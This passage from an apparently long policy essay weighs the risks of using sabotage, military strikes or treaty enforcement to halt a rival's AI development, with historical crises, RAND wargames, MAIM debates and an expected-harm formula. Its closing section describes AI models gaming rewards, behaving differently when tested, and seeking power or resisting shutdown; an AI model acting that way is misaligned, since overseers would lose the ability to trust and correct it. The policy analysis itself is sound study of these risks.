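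The usual arguments against bombing Chinese data centers would then be weaker. American forces would already be in position, trade between the two countries would have collapsed, and many officials might expect a war anyway, so hitting data centers would seem to add less danger than it had in peacetime. If those data centers also helped Chinese commanders plan operations or find American ships, the US military would have an ordinary wartime reason to attack them.

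Combining the AI dispute with one over Taiwan would make both harder to settle. Chinese leaders might accept limits on an AI project in return for an end to the bombing, but not if the deal looked like a retreat over Taiwan. Washington might refuse to limit its own AI work while Chinese ships surrounded the island. A mediator would have to find terms that covered both disputes, and any fighting at sea could wreck an agreement about data centers.

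The two governments could try to keep the dispute over AI separate from the one over Taiwan. The United States could attack without using the bases nearest Taiwan and repeat that its policy on the island had not changed. China could retaliate elsewhere. But both would be giving up military advantages when they most wanted them.

### Nuclear states that fought and stopped

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy faced a decision much like the one considered here. The Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and his military advisers wanted to bomb them before they were ready. The air force could not promise to destroy them all, and General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy to expect a strike to destroy about 90 percent of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which gave both governments time to negotiate.

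Both sides still nearly lost control of the crisis. On October 27 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb an air defense site if this happened, but he held back. The Americans also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invading army. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

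In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Many historians think Beijing wanted to discourage Soviet pressure along the border, but Soviet leaders saw China as aggressive and perhaps irrational. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao Zedong, a Chinese operator insulted him and refused to put the call through. Fighting broke out again in August, and by October Chinese leaders were so afraid of a nuclear attack that they left Beijing and put their forces on alert.

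The crisis eased after Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing's airport in September and the two sides began border talks in October. Each could go back to holding roughly the territory it had held before, but a country whose data centers had been destroyed could not restore its earlier position so easily.

The most recent cases involve India and Pakistan. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and India responded by bombing what it called a terrorist camp inside Pakistan. The next day Pakistan dropped bombs near Indian military positions, which it said it had missed on purpose, and shot down an Indian fighter. It captured the pilot and returned him two days later, which helped end the fighting.

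In May 2025, after gunmen had killed 26 civilians in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. It called the attack "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. Within four days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. One of the bases India hit was near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire began that same day. India and the United States disagreed about how much American diplomacy had contributed to it.

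India's announcement in 2025 did not keep the fighting to its original targets, but Indian and Pakistani leaders still found a way to stop. Both could tell their publics that they had won, and neither had lost anything essential to its survival. They could also use help from the United States, which had more influence over them than any country has over Washington and Beijing. The channel that the US and Chinese governments have announced for AI incidents might partly make up for this.

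### What Breakwater and other games add

RAND has built a game called Breakwater to study attacks on a rival's AI program. A country might attack to secure its own lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first, using military force, cyberwarfare or other means beyond normal peacetime policy. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026), the researchers want to know when competitors would attack, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

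The game is new, and RAND describes the results of its early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Researchers can use these to decide what to examine in later plays, but not to estimate how often a real attack would lead to war.

*Cyber Surprise*, a 2025 RAND exercise, gives a clearer picture of how officials might reason. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes its six sessions, in which analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played members of the US president's national security cabinet. In the scenario, a new Chinese AI system was repairing weaknesses in Chinese networks so quickly that American spies were losing their access. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, and crippled systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence pointed to Beijing, but the attacks might have come from a third party or from an AI that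 its operators no longer controlled.

Many players wanted to escalate anyway, though they knew little about how powerful the Chinese system was or how it compared with American ones. They proposed sabotaging the system or using their remaining access before it disappeared, and several spoke of having to "use it or lose it". Everyone played an American official, so the sessions did not test how a Chinese leadership would have responded.

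*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI systems played two nuclear states with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson say the source of AI escalation is still unknown. AI players may not behave like people, so such a game is weak evidence of what human leaders would do.

### Why nobody can give the odds

No one has measured the probability that an attack on a nuclear power's AI program would lead to a general war, because no such attack has taken place. Counting the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, nuclear states have fought each other four times (the other fights were in 1969, 2019 and 2025), and none of these fights became a general war. If the chance had been 1 percent each time, all four would have stayed limited 96 percent of the time. At 20 percent, all four would still have stayed limited 41 percent of the time.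 Four cases are therefore too few to distinguish a small risk from a very large one, and none of them was about a technology that either side expected to decide its future.

Even the people closest to a crisis may not know how likely it is to lead to war. Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war over Cuba had been between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, sat in the same meetings and later put it at about one in a hundred.

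## Using the threat of force to keep a halt in place

Even if the fighting stayed limited, an attack on a rival's AI program would not stop it for good. The rival would still have researchers and copies of its AI models. In the 2026 strike model, large attacks delayed the rival by only about one to five years. Barnett and Scher think the world could need decades of research before safely resuming work on the most advanced AI. A government that wanted to stop a rival for that long would have to keep threatening new attacks or get the rival to agree to stop.

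### Why it is harder to compel than to deter

In his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling used two cars to explain the difference between deterrence and compellence. In deterrence, a driver parks across a road and waits, leaving the next driver to decide whether to crash. Compellence is like threatening to ram a parked car unless it moves. The driver making the threat has to set off first, and go so fast that only the other driver can prevent the collision. Similarly, a government that makes a compellent threat usually has to start doing something harmful before anyone believes it.

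A state making such a threat may have to keep up the pressure until the other side gives in, so it needs a form of pressure that it can itself bear for a long time. Schelling admired slow methods such as blockades for this reason. In 1945, when French troops refused to leave an Italian valley they had occupied, President Truman stopped supplying the French army until they withdrew. Export controls on chips work in much the same way, but China makes some of its own chips, whereas the French army depended entirely on American supplies.

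A compellent threat needs a deadline long enough for the target to comply but short enough to force it to. A company can stop a training run in minutes, but dismantling its data centers could take months, and a developer close to superintelligence might build it in that time. The government making the threat also has to decide how much to demand. An order to stop further development is fairly simple, but an order to reverse it could mean switching off the newest model, deleting it, or giving up the chips that trained it.

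Every threat needs a promise to leave the target alone if it obeys. A state that deters a rival keeps this promise every day it doesn't attack, but one that compels a rival to change its behavior can't show in advance that its first demand will be its last. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion is more likely to succeed if the target believes both the threat and the promise.

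The promise would be especially hard to believe in a dispute over AI. A country that gave up its best models while its rival kept similar ones would find it harder to refuse the next demand. Its leaders might also think of Libya, which abandoned its nuclear weapons program in 2003. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan government.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state threatened to use force unless another changed the existing situation. Targets complied in full with fewer than half of these threats. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on more than 200 such threats, finds that states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than others, even when they had nuclear superiority over the target. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

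These figures don't give the odds that a threat over AI would work. Sechser included threats that may have been insincere, such as demands so harsh that the leaders making them probably hoped for a refusal. He left out unspoken threats, which may sometimes work without leaving much of a record. But few of the targets were told to give up something they thought their state's survival depended on, and a country ordered to stop its AI development might see AI that way.

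Under Sechser's rules, a warning not to begin fully automated AI research would count as deterrence, and an order to close a working data center as compellence. The target might see both as compellence. Sechser cites a scholarly dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s. Americans thought the threats protected Taiwan, while China saw them as an attempt to make it accept the division of its country. Two countries racing to develop the same technology could similarly disagree about which of them was trying to change the status quo.

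### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a form of deterrence. They argue that a state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and that the AI might destroy those rivals if the state lost control. They expect governments that understand this to sabotage the project before it is finished. They think governments can do this because advanced AI depends on large, conspicuous data centers. If every state expects such sabotage, none should dare to make a bid for dominance.

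The sabotage would escalate in steps. It would begin with espionage, to find out what to attack. Insiders or hackers might then secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, the attacker could turn to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. Kinetic strikes could follow, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt they would be necessary. In the worst case, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

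They do not expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. Governments would have to tell each other what they might do and in what order, so that a rival did not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would protect their models from terrorists but would not try to secure them completely against other great powers. They would also accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examined a project's code and reported only whether it complied.

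Each country would therefore have to leave one of its most valuable industries open to attack by its main rival. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. It limited American and Soviet missile defenses, which helped keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation. Barnett and Scher ask what a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like.

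But the United States and the Soviet Union left their cities exposed while protecting the weapons they would use to retaliate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by depending on both sides being able to destroy something important in a first strike.

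### One estimate of its chances

Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives a probability for each. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is trying to stop it. The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier claims being true.

| Claim | Probability | Best reason to believe it | Best reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into military dominance | Even superintelligence might not overcome China's nuclear deterrent |
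| China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | About 60% | Chinese leaders would not trust a dominant United States to respect their country's sovereignty | They would fear American retaliation and a wider war |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | About 60% | Most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China could offer to slow down too | American developers might be able to continue in hardened or scattered sites |

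Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China would cause a serious delay and the United States would refuse to back down. The two countries would be most likely to keep attacking each other in that case, though this would not necessarily lead to a general war.

The estimate may be too low because Delaney counts the second claim as true only if attacks delay American AI. If Washington slowed down because it feared sabotage, MAIM would have succeeded without an attack, but the second claim would be false.

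The three probabilities are personal judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. The combined probability would be about 51 percent if each were 80 percent, but about 13 percent if each were 50 percent. Delaney also notes that the claims affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

In a footnote, Delaney mentions a practical weakness in the second claim. China apparently cannot strike the American mainland with long-range missiles in a way that Washington would know was non-nuclear. If sabotage failed, China's next step could therefore be a strike that Americans mistook for a nuclear attack. The United States has more options between sabotage and nuclear war, so the two countries would not be threatening each other on equal terms.

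### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr published an early critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025). They object that a state which gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is essentially what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

Suppose a government values finishing its project at 100, and values giving it up or losing it to sabotage at zero. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, carrying on is still worth 20. The rival can change this calculation by threatening further punishment if the project fails. To make giving up the better choice, the harm from that punishment has to exceed 25. If sabotage works only half the time, the harm has to exceed 100.

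David Abecassis of MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which threatens to make a project fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens other harm. MAIM begins as denial, but he expects sabotage only to delay a determined rival. To stop such a rival, a state would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, and threats of punishment are more likely to lead to escalation.

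Abecassis has also watched the United States and China sabotage each other's projects in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The sabotage usually slowed both countries, but he had not yet seen a session in which espionage, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small, but the outcomes agree with the strike model's results on delay.

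Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the rival never stops. It could push the rival away from the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research. Protecting its project against sabotage would also take money and time the rival could have spent on research. If the rival ignored every warning and hardened its sites, other governments would know more about its intentions and could justify stronger action.

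This is a good defense of MAIM as a way to slow AI down, but in making it they give up much of the claim that MAIM could keep a halt in place. Their last point also suggests that if the threat failed, stronger action would follow. They call this "sober next steps", which presumably include the attacks that the threat was meant to make unnecessary.

A reward for stopping could replace some of the threatened punishment. Suppose the state making the threat offers to stop its own AI project too, and this makes stopping worth 30 to its rival. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, stopping is now the rival's better choice without any further punishment. If the chance is 50 percent, the necessary punishment falls from 100 to 40. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI if it was frightened enough to attack American projects. A state that demanded a halt while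 continuing to race would still need to threaten the full punishment.

### Whether anyone would carry it out

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat is credible. As Mazarr later summarized their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most developers have poor security, that data centers are too big and hot to move underground easily, and that rivals could block the supply of chips for months or years. Defending against all of this would take time and make a developer less competitive.

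Both sides are partly right, because damaging a country's AI industry is much easier than stopping it. The answer may also change if governments start protecting their data centers. Officials in the UAE are already considering building them underground, which suggests that a government under enough pressure will pay for protection.

Another problem, according to Wildeford and Delaney, is that the target can make threats of its own. The United States has hinted that it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could reinforce their fear of war by promising massive retaliation and hardening its data centers, though Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky.

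They also compare MAIM with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that AI lacks four, including clear red lines and reliable ways to identify an attacker, and that the other three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this an unfair test because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state sabotages a dangerous project before it can do harm. They compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

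The reply addresses the comparison but not the fear of retaliation. A state can sabotage its rival's AI without first having to survive a nuclear attack, but it still has to worry about how the rival will respond. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons with which to deter the United States.

Critics also doubt that leaders would see the danger clearly enough to act. Most people now regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data center as outrageous. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition rather than a moment when China suddenly falls behind for good. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little justification to study a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. The two also expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, noting that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply is plausible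 for espionage and small cyberattacks but less convincing for missile strikes, which a president would have to approve personally.

### Whether the threat would make war more likely

Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other obsessively, without knowing when the danger had become serious enough to justify an attack. The threat of attack would also give each side a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to block an attack.

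Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for these dangers, as they do for poor visibility. They argue that without MAIM, governments would still fear each other but have no shared understanding of what might provoke an attack. In their view, talks, inspections and a known order of escalation could only help. This is their best argument, and Mazarr accepts part of it, since he also wants better intelligence and more openness between the two countries.

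Besides holding talks, governments under MAIM would prepare ways to attack each other's AI and avoid protecting their own too well. These steps might make a small, early act of sabotage less likely to turn into a war, but they would make a surprise attack easier.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how the arrangement could become more dangerous over time. Developers will probably improve their security as their work becomes more valuable, and may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. Better surveillance could make it harder for saboteurs to get inside. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a state could enforce the halt only by threatening to fire missiles. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there.

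This would remove the gradual escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on. A state could no longer send a warning by sabotaging a training run, and would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the same could happen if only one of the rivals lost its milder options. They also expect large data centers to become less necessary as software and chips improve and new ways emerge to spread training among many sites, which would leave fewer useful targets for missiles.

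They also object that countries that threaten each other for years will want AI systems that can prevail over a powerful enemy, and that such systems may be more likely to seek power for themselves. The delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but the hostility might make that task harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation but think deterrence deserves further study.

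Some critics would give up the threat altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each keeps up technically and makes its infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes discouraging attacks by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress. If these plans worked, they would reduce the danger of preventive war but also make it harder to enforce a halt from outside.

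### Turning the threat into a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a treaty that relies on trust alone. They argue that armed forces want some of the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of cheating and continue development in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja still hope that mutual threats could lead to a treaty, because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines MAIM with earlier plans for centralized international control.

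Barnett and Scher want countries to build and then use an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They compare this with a world in which countries only threaten to sabotage each other. The ratings in this comparison are their own judgments.

| Danger | Halt by agreement | Threats of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | Low | Medium |
| Misuse of AI | Low | Low |
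| War | Low | High |
| Lasting harmful institutions, such as a global dictatorship | Medium | Medium |

The low rating for war applies to a halt that countries have agreed to. It leaves out the danger of forcing an unwilling great power to join, so it cannot justify using force to get that agreement.

In 2023, Yudkowsky called for airstrikes to enforce a treaty. He wanted governments to track AI chips and set a worldwide limit on the computing power that anyone, including armed forces, could use for training. MIRI notes that the members would enforce the limit even against countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

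Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, kept the main elements of this plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Other countries would first warn a country that insisted on building an unmonitored data center. If it went ahead, they would destroy the site by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional strikes, even if the country threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

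MIRI's researchers then turned the idea into a draft agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs, require monitoring of large groups of chips, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Enforcement would begin with measures such as sanctions and could escalate to military action to disable AI hardware. Members would promise not to treat a justified enforcement action as aggression or retaliate against it.

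That promise is the main thing consent would add. In an unannounced attack, the victim has to guess whether the attacker wants to stop one project or start a war. Members of an agreement would already know which activities were forbidden and what could follow a violation, and inspectors could explain what they had found before anyone used force. A government could also stop its AI work without giving in to an enemy, because its rival would be stopping too.

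But a government that had broken the agreement might break this promise as well. If American aircraft bombed a site near Beijing, Chinese commanders could not use a clause that China had signed ten years earlier to work out where the next bombs would fall. Consent makes restraint easier to explain and plan for, but both sides could still retaliate.

Countries would also need assurances that lasted beyond the halt. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have those systems block attempts to build one without the rule. He doubts that Washington would accept this constraint. China would also have to check that the rule was there and that nobody could remove it.

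### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors would start with chips, because few companies can make the best ones. Governments could keep records of who owned each chip, install cameras that reveal tampering and inspect data centers in person. They could also require chips to report their location. Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive checks under treaties such as Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity.

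Counting chips would become less useful as software improved. Suppose an agreement barred countries from training a model on more than 100,000 advanced chips. If the number of chips needed to match a model trained at that limit halved each year, it would fall to about 3,100 after five years. Those chips would use less than 4 megawatts, at the power per chip that Epoch AI estimates for Google's site in Nebraska. Epoch's analysts are already likely to miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

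Members could respond by lowering the limit every year, which would bring more and more ordinary computers under inspection. They could also restrict research on more efficient methods, but that would require them to monitor what people were thinking and writing, which is much harder than monitoring buildings. Barnett and Scher add that countries might have to delete their most capable models if those models could automate AI research, and that other countries would struggle to check that no copy remained.

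Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that inspections could expose secrets a country had good reason to protect. An inspector who could see how a company trained its model might take the method back to their own country. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to check that a developer is obeying the rules while revealing as little else as possible.

Countries could also give themselves more time to respond to cheating by dismantling some data centers and chip plants. A state that broke the agreement would then need longer to build a dangerous model, so inspectors would have months to investigate a suspicious site, and governments would have time to try sanctions before they considered bombing. Barnett and Scher compare dismantling these facilities with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose members destroyed some of their own warships.

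Iraq shows how force and inspections can work together. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its most dangerous weapons, and inspectors went there to destroy them. Iraq obstructed the inspectors and hid evidence, and the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

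The arrangement kept Iraq from rebuilding its nuclear program for 12 years, but it did not convince American leaders that they were safe. It also offered Iraq little reward for complying. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should be lifted if Iraq met its weapons obligations, which left Iraq facing a threat without a believable promise of relief. Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, with no nuclear weapons, and inspectors in the United States or China would have far less power to demand entry to a locked building.

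### If a great power refuses

An agreement that included both the United States and China would cover most of the world's advanced AI development. With help from Taiwan and a few other suppliers, the two countries could deny others the chips needed for a large AI project, so they would seldom need force. A country that tried anyway might have nuclear weapons, as Russia and North Korea do, but it would struggle to get the computing power.

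If China refused to join, its government would see an American-led agreement as an alliance against it. The members could restrict China's supply of chips, as the United States already does, and offer trade or a share in the benefits of AI in return for joining. If those measures failed, they would have to accept China's AI development or threaten a nuclear power with force. If the United States had stopped its own AI work, it could more believably present the threat as a safety measure, but China could still retaliate.

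Enforcing a halt on the United States would be even harder. It has most of the computing power and the strongest conventional forces, and the strike model's author considers a large Chinese attack on it almost infeasible. Other countries could try to interrupt its chip supply or sabotage its laboratories, but they could not realistically keep it from rebuilding. A lasting worldwide halt therefore depends on American consent, even if the treaty allows airstrikes.

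A great power could also join and later leave. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Members of an AI agreement could make leaving slower by keeping chips at monitored sites or in other members' territory, but a government determined to leave could seize any chips on its own soil.

### The law on preventive force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data centers could therefore break the law even if it never attacked.

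Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, usually citing the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

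Training an AI model would almost never meet this test, because it takes weeks or months and the other government has time to try diplomacy or sanctions. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that sabotage would then be self-defense. Their argument describes how governments may come to see the danger, but current law does not support it. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favor.

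The law is less clear about cyberattacks. Many lawyers judge them by their effects, so an attack that destroyed cooling equipment would probably count as a use of force. One that corrupted a training run might not, but it could still violate the target's sovereignty.

A treaty would not remove these limits. It binds only the states that join it, so its members could not use it to justify the bombing of non-members that Yudkowsky proposed. A member could consent in advance to enforcement on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent is still valid if its government objects at the time of the strike.

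The Security Council can authorize force against a threat to international peace even when nobody has attacked. It could decide that an uncontrolled AI project was such a threat and authorize an attack on a small country's data center. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its resolutions, so it could not authorize an attack on a data center belonging to one of those five unless that country agreed.

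The United States tried to avoid this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Its envoy Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy. Under his plan, violators were sure to be punished, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or to wait for American disarmament, and tested its own bomb three years later.

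## Comparing the risk of a forced halt with the risk of the race

When the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, American leaders had to choose between attacking and accepting a Soviet bomb. A government whose rival refused to stop developing AI would face a similar choice. Attacking could start a general war, while letting the race continue could lead to an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

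### How much risk of war an attack could justify

Four quantities are enough for a simple comparison:

- r is the chance of an AI catastrophe if the race continues.
- r′ is the chance of an AI catastrophe after an attack that does not lead to a general war. It is an average that includes attacks that fail.
- s is the chance that the attack leads to a general war.
- w is how bad that war would be compared with the AI catastrophe. It is 1 if they are equally bad and 0.5 if the war is half as bad.

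Suppose an attack has probability s of starting a general war, which would cause harm w and end the race. If the attack doesn't start a general war, the expected harm from the race afterward is r′. The expected harm from attacking is then sw + (1 − s)r′, and the expected harm from letting the race continue without an attack is r. Attacking is the lesser risk when s(w − r′) is below r − r′.

| Chance of AI catastrophe if the race continues (r) | Chance after an attack without general war (r′) | How bad war is (w) | Attacking is the lesser risk if the chance of war (s) is |
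|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1 | Below 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 1 | Below 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 1 | Below 29% |
| 95% | 90% | 1 | Below 50% |
| 20% | 15% | 0.5 | Below 14% |
| 20% | 15% | 0.1 | At any level |

In the first row, an attack that stays limited lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If it leads to war, the harm is 85 points greater than if it had stayed limited, so the attack reduces expected harm only if the chance of war is below 5/85, or about 6 percent. In the fourth row, a limited attack also lowers the risk by 5 points, but the chance of war only has to be below 50 percent, because war adds little to the harm expected by someone who already thinks a catastrophe is almost certain.

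These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Published guesses about the danger from AI vary widely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. They also quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who gave 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. These figures are only a rough guide to r because they don't separate the danger of racing from that of developing AI more slowly, and they don't show how far an attack would lower r.

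The limit on s applies to the whole campaign. If each raid had a 1 percent chance of starting a general war, the total risk from six raids would be about 6 percent, which would reach the limit in the first row.

An attacker might also hit the wrong project. In the earlier example of a faulty warning sign, only about 30 percent of the flagged projects were close to superintelligence. If an attack gained the 5 points only when it hit one of those, the average gain would be 1.5 points, and the limit on the chance of war would fall to about 2 percent.

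### How bad a war would be

The value of w depends partly on whom a leader cares about. A president who thought mainly of Americans might consider a nuclear war almost as bad as human extinction, since the war could kill most of them. Someone who cared most about humanity's long-term survival might consider the war much less bad than extinction, because the survivors could rebuild. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive the wars, cyberattacks and biological weapons that AI might bring, but not an AI that permanently took power from people.

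If w is as low as 0.1, attacking comes out better in the formula even when war is certain, because the war counts as 10 points of harm and the race as 20. This assumes that war ends the race for good. Survivors would probably still know how to build AI, and they might be less careful than before. If they faced a 15 percent chance of an AI catastrophe after the war, and this were added to the harm from the war itself, attacking would come out better only if s were below 50 percent. With w at 0.5, the same addition would lower the limit on s from 14 percent to 10 percent.

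A nuclear war could also do lasting damage far from the fighting, because smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Scientists disagree about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be. Delaney, writing for IAPS, argues that avoiding escalation should come first if a nuclear winter would be bad enough and threats of sabotage made it likely enough. But he thinks a forced slowdown could be worth the risk of some missile strikes if nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause.

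Delaney also considers how good the future would be if nothing went wrong, which the formula leaves out. A person who expected a future dominated by the United States to be much better than one shared with China would have more reason to want the United States to race. Most people live in neither country, and they could starve in a nuclear winter or die in an AI catastrophe without having had any say in the decision.

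### The race's own dangers

Rendall and colleagues argue in an October 2026 paper that racing has three dangers. A country could be overtaken by its rival, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. r covers only the loss of control.

At most one country can win the race, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They find that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke it to start. Even if the United States won, its monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator at home.

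A government that fears being overtaken might attack even if the attack did nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. Bombing Chinese data centers might keep the United States ahead for a while, but it would not make American AI safer. Being overtaken also matters less for the world as a whole than for the American or Chinese government, since one country's loss is partly the other's gain.

The race could itself cause a war, which adds to its expected harm. If it has a 5 percent chance of causing a general war and the other inputs are the same as in the first row, the expected harm from continuing it rises from 20 points to 24, and the limit on s rises from 6 percent to about 11 percent. But s then has to include wars that break out later, because the two countries would probably start racing again after the attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compared the race with a standoff based on threats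 of sabotage and could not determine which had the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

The danger of losing control comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers reward an AI for behavior they want, but it may find unintended ways to earn the reward. It may also behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently later. Tests cannot establish whether an AI has the intended goals, because advanced models can often detect a test and sometimes change their behavior in response.

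A superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI might seek power and resist attempts to stop it. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is. They quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

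Racing makes the alignment problem harder to solve. It leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and encourages secrecy. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to work together and for the public to debate the risks. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

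The outcome may also depend on the least careful developer. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programs on AGI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If ten developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18 percent. Destroying one developer's project would lower that chance only to about 17 percent.

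### What the extra time would be worth

An attack might delay a rival by a few years, but r′ depends on what people do with those years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why time matters. In the model, developers can safely handle AI up to a certain level of ability, and safety research raises that level. The danger begins when they build AI beyond it. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from the models at each level before stronger ones replace them.

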